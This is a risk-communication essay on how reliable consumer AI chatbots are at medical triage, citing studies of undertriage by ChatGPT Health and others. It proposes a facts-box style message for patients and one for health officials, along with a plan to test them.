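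A Google study suggests that developers can fix part of the conversation problem. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini. One let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, and the other four asked for more information first. Those four included the right diagnosis in their top five suggestions in 72 to 78 percent of cases, and each was more accurate than the user-led version.

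But that study measured only diagnosis, not urgency. The researchers could check the diagnosis only for the 1,228 people who reported one from a clinician. That group probably excludes anyone who wrongly stayed at home, the people a message about urgent care most needs to reach.

The most useful evidence on triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care, comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The study tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January. Doctors wrote the cases, and the researchers varied details such as the patient's race and sex. The table covers the cases with a single correct answer.

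| Correct advice | Answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% |

The last row covers only two emergencies, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood), so its miss rate of about half doesn't apply to emergencies in general. ChatGPT Health recommended waiting a day or two in 33 of the 64 answers, 28 of them about asthma. In a separate check with stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, it missed no emergencies in 128 answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognizes classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how a condition is progressing. That is plausible, but it is based on only two scenarios.

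The test also made ChatGPT Health choose one of four options, but ordinary answers are less clear-cut. *CARE-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a reply about dizziness that combined self-care advice, instructions to get urgent help if certain symptoms appeared, and a request for more information.

Later models still sometimes undertriage, meaning they give advice that is not urgent enough. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 study of questions about breathing problems, found that GPT-5.5 did best of three models, but all three undertriaged some cases.

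AI advice can help people judge how urgently symptoms need care. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 600 people in Germany judged the urgency of a real patient's symptoms before and after seeing advice. Among those who saw advice from Ada, a symptom-checking app, the share of correct judgments rose from 53.2 to 64.5 percent. Among those who saw ChatGPT's advice, it stayed at about 54 percent. The researchers entered the symptoms themselves, so the trial did not test conversations between people and chatbots, where much went wrong in the Oxford study.

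### The drug facts box

Medicine already has a format for telling the public how well a drug works, called the drug facts box. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two doctors at Dartmouth, developed it with their colleague Gilbert Welch. It is a one-page table showing what happened to people who took a medicine and to similar people who did not. For example, their box for the sleeping pill Lunesta showed that people who took it fell asleep 15 minutes faster and slept 37 minutes longer than people who took a placebo.

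Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2009) reported two randomized trials in *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms*. Participants received real magazine advertisements for two drugs. For half the participants, the researchers replaced the page of small print in each advertisement with a facts box about the drug.

| | With the box | With the small print |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that one heartburn drug was much more effective | 70% | 8% |
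| Chose that drug | 68% | 31% |
| Correctly stated the benefit of a statin | 72% | 9% |

In the small-print group, 65 percent overestimated the statin's benefit by a factor of ten or more. The trials were fairly small, with 231 and 219 participants, and the choices were hypothetical. The comparison also favored the table, because the small print generally left out how well the drugs worked. The trials therefore show that ordinary readers can understand and use such numbers, which many people had doubted, but not that a table is better than a clear paragraph with the same numbers.

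Regulators considered the box but did not make it compulsory. In 2009, an advisory committee recommended that the FDA adopt it as a standard. The 2010 health care law then required the agency to consider it, and in 2011 the agency said it needed at least three more years. In 2023, it issued nonbinding guidance on presenting numbers in consumer advertisements.

The box's most useful feature for AI is the column for people who did not take the drug, because a chatbot's accuracy alone cannot show whether people are better off using it. The Oxford trial included a similar comparison group, and people with and without a chatbot chose the right level of care about equally often.

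### The decision and the expert model

The message follows the five steps of the mental models approach. It is for an adult in the United States who is at home with new or worsening symptoms, has just read a chatbot's answer, and is deciding whether to seek urgent care now.

The outcome depends on how serious the condition is and how fast it is changing, how much of this the chatbot has learned, whether its advice is right, and whether the person follows it. ChatGPT Health did worst when a patient was deteriorating, so the condition also affects whether the advice is right. The outcome also depends on who else the person can ask, such as a nurse on the telephone.

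Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about symptoms and 20 of them have an emergency. The chatbot sends ten of those 20 to the emergency room and tells the other 990 people that they do not need to go. That advice is right for 980 of the 990, or 99 percent. Someone who had asked about colds and sprains for a year would have seen almost nothing but good advice. Advertising the 99 percent figure would be accurate but dangerous, because the chatbot misses half of all emergencies.

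None of ChatGPT Health's 128 answers about problems that patients could treat at home sent them to the emergency room, so advice to go there is a strong signal. Advice to wait deserves less trust, especially when someone is getting worse.

### What readers probably believe

Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people as they used Ada or ChatGPT. These interviews provide some of the research on people's beliefs that most documents about AI lack. Other beliefs appear in the Oxford transcripts and in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, a 2026 study of people who had asked AI about their symptoms.

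| Belief | Status |
|---|---|
| A chatbot knows more medicine than I do | Documented in the German interviews |
| A medical app uses a database that "doesn't lie" | Documented, from one person using Ada |
| An answer that refers to my own details is trustworthy | Documented in the German interviews |
| A confident answer is probably right | Documented, from the Oxford trial |
| AI is for symptoms that don't seem to need a doctor yet | Documented in the 2026 study |
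| The chatbot would ask if I had left out something important | Needs interviews |
| Good advice about my cold means it would spot an emergency | Needs interviews |
| "See a doctor tomorrow" is always the cautious answer | Needs interviews |

The fifth belief matters most for the message. People who turn to a chatbot because their symptoms seem minor are already inclined to wait, so mistaken advice to wait would confirm what they think. The last belief would make this worse, because a recommendation to see a doctor within two days sounds careful even when the patient needs an ambulance.

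Readers cannot easily spot a bad answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated some models' answers clearly higher than others, while ten laypeople rated them all favorably. Few people check the answers elsewhere, either. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), Yun and Bickmore surveyed 63 people who had used chatbots for health information. Of these, 30 had followed the advice and 12 had checked it against another source. Both samples are small.

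### A draft for patients

The following draft is an illustration, not medical advice. Doctors would have to review it, particularly its short list of danger signs, before anyone used it.

> If you ask a chatbot about your symptoms and it tells you to go to the emergency room, go. If it says you can wait, don't rely on that when you are getting worse, especially if you have asthma or diabetes. In early 2026, researchers tested ChatGPT Health on asthma attacks and diabetes emergencies that all needed the emergency room. In 33 of 64 answers, it advised seeing a doctor in a day or two. Call 911 if you have chest pain, are struggling to breathe or are getting worse fast. You don't need to ask a chatbot first. If you aren't sure, call your doctor's office or a nurse line.

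The draft leaves out ChatGPT Health's perfect record on strokes and severe allergic reactions because it might encourage someone with signs of a stroke to consult a chatbot instead of calling 911 right away. It also leaves out how language models work, since an explanation would take up half the space without changing what the reader should do. Advice on what to tell the chatbot was harder to leave out, because so many people in the Oxford trial omitted something. But nobody has shown that a line of advice would fix this, and a reader who wrote a fuller description might then trust a bad answer more.

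The message gives counts because "33 of 64" shows that the figure comes from a particular test. But *Communicating Data About the Benefits and Harms of Treatment* (Woloshin and Schwartz, 2011), a study of nearly 3,000 adults, found that readers understood percentages slightly better than counts out of 1,000. A second version with "about half" would be worth testing.

### A draft for a health official

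A state health official deciding whether to recommend chatbots needs different facts, because the decision affects everyone in the state, including people with minor complaints. This draft, also an illustration, borrows the layout of the drug facts box.

We advise against recommending a general chatbot for deciding on urgent care yet. In a test with 2024 models, about 43 in 100 members of the public chose the right level of care, with or without a chatbot. ChatGPT Health was tested alone in early 2026. It missed the emergency in 33 of 64 answers about asthma attacks and diabetes emergencies, but in none of 128 answers about stroke and three other classic emergencies. For problems treatable at home, it sent people to a doctor in 83 of 128 answers. We found no published trial of the public using a 2026 chatbot to choose a level of care. We suggest that the department ask the company for a trial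 in which members of the public use the current version. The trial should count missed emergencies and needless visits separately, and compare both with what people do now.

The last sentence of the draft matters because a chatbot that misses many emergencies could still improve on people's own judgment. In the German trial, people recognized 68.2 percent of emergencies before seeing ChatGPT's advice and 90.9 percent after, but the share of self-care cases they got right fell from 16.3 to 8.1 percent.

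Suppose 100,000 residents a year ask a chatbot about symptoms, 2,000 of them with emergencies and 40,000 with problems they could treat at home. At the German rates, about 450 more people would get emergency care and 3,300 more would seek care they did not need. Many officials would accept about seven needless visits for each extra emergency caught. But the emergency percentages are consistent with a group of only 22 people, in which five more got it right, and Kopka and colleagues could not rule out that the difference was due to chance. An official would need a much larger trial before relying on the estimate of 450.

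A vendor might cite more favorable evidence, such as *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a September 2025 test in which 27 of 30 results from two chatbots and the NHS's online symptom checker matched the correct answer. No patients took part, and the chatbots had the complete case from the start. The Oxford trial suggests that an official who hears "90 percent accurate" should ask whether patients typed in the symptoms themselves.

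Recommending symptom apps in general would be no safer. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found that the apps' accuracy ranged from 11.5 to 90 percent. A department would have to name a specific app that it had evidence for. The federal disclosure rule for clinicians' software would not supply that evidence, because it does not cover chatbots that patients use at home.

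The main argument against the draft's advice is that people will use chatbots whatever a health department recommends. In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, Flashman (2026), of the charity Patient Safety Learning, asks whether the NHS should therefore teach patients to use commercial chatbots more safely. A department can teach safer use without endorsing a product, and the patient message is an attempt to do so. Teaching people to write better questions is harder to justify until someone shows that it leads to better decisions.

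Some governments have gone further than teaching. The US government runs its own chatbot, America.gov. For *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026), a doctor writing for CBS News, asked it 37 questions, and it got some right and some wrong. The questions covered subjects such as autism and vaccines, so even a perfect score would not have shown that the chatbot could recognize an asthma attack.

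### Testing the patient message

The closest thing to a test so far is a November 2026 experiment with 500 people. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard disclaimer with cards describing the risks of asking language models about health. The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, and cards specific to health lowered it further. They did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot.

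Confidence is a doubtful goal, because people who have learned that advice to wait may be wrong should feel less sure. The experiment also did not measure whether people followed good advice more often than bad, so it cannot show whether they became better at telling the two apart or simply trusted the advice less. A test of the patient message would have to measure people's decisions.

Testing would begin with 10 to 15 people, including some with asthma or diabetes, saying what they think as they read the draft beside a real chatbot answer. The draft depends on readers being able to tell whether an answer means "go" or "wait", and they might not be able to tell from a reply like the one about dizziness. If they couldn't, the first two instructions would need rewriting before anything else.

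A larger group would then take a short comprehension quiz:

1. What should you do if a chatbot's answer is to go to the emergency room?
2. True or false: chatbots are wrong about half of all medical questions. How sure are you, from 50 to 100 percent?
3. A neighbor with asthma has used her inhaler four times without relief. A chatbot's answer is to see a doctor tomorrow. What should she do?
4. A friend has had a mild sore throat for three days and can eat and drink. A chatbot's answer is to rest at home. What should he do?

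The second question checks for the most likely misreading of "33 of 64". The fourth checks whether readers have concluded that they should never believe a chatbot. Resting is a reasonable choice for the friend, and a message that led him to go to the emergency room would have done harm.

The main experiment would use new scenarios involving medical conditions that the message does not mention. Half the participants would see the message, and the other half would see "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." All of them would then read descriptions of symptoms, each with a chatbot's answer, and choose what to do. In some cases the chatbot would correctly advise going to the emergency room. In others it would advise waiting, which would be right for a patient with a mild, stable problem but wrong for one who was getting worse.

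Of the 990 people whom the imaginary chatbot told to wait, ten had emergencies. Suppose all 990 see the disclaimer, and the advice is followed by 80 percent of those who were correctly told to wait and 60 percent of those who were wrongly told to.

| | Follow correct advice to wait | Follow wrong advice to wait | Extra emergencies caught | Extra needless calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 80% | 60% | – | – |
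| A message that works | 75% | 40% | 2 | 49 |
| A message that only lowers trust | 60% | 40% | 2 | 196 |

Both messages help catch two more emergencies, but the second leads to four times as many needless calls. Even 196 calls to a nurse might be worth making to save two lives, so the draft directs unsure readers to call a nurse before going to an emergency room. If they all went to the emergency room, the crowding could delay care for other patients.

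The researchers should decide what counts as failure before they collect data. A reasonable rule is that the message fails unless it reduces reliance on wrong advice to wait by at least 10 percentage points more than it reduces reliance on correct advice to wait. The message that works passes because it reduces reliance on wrong advice by 20 points and on correct advice by 5, while the one that only lowers trust fails because it reduces both by 20. A message should also fail if it makes people less willing to go to the emergency room when the chatbot correctly advises it. If each person judged one case of each kind, roughly 650 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

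A message that passed would still need a second trial in which people described the symptoms to a current chatbot in their own words, because much of the information in the Oxford trial was lost at that stage. Language models playing patients would be cheaper, but when the Oxford researchers tried them, they did not make the mistakes that real people made.
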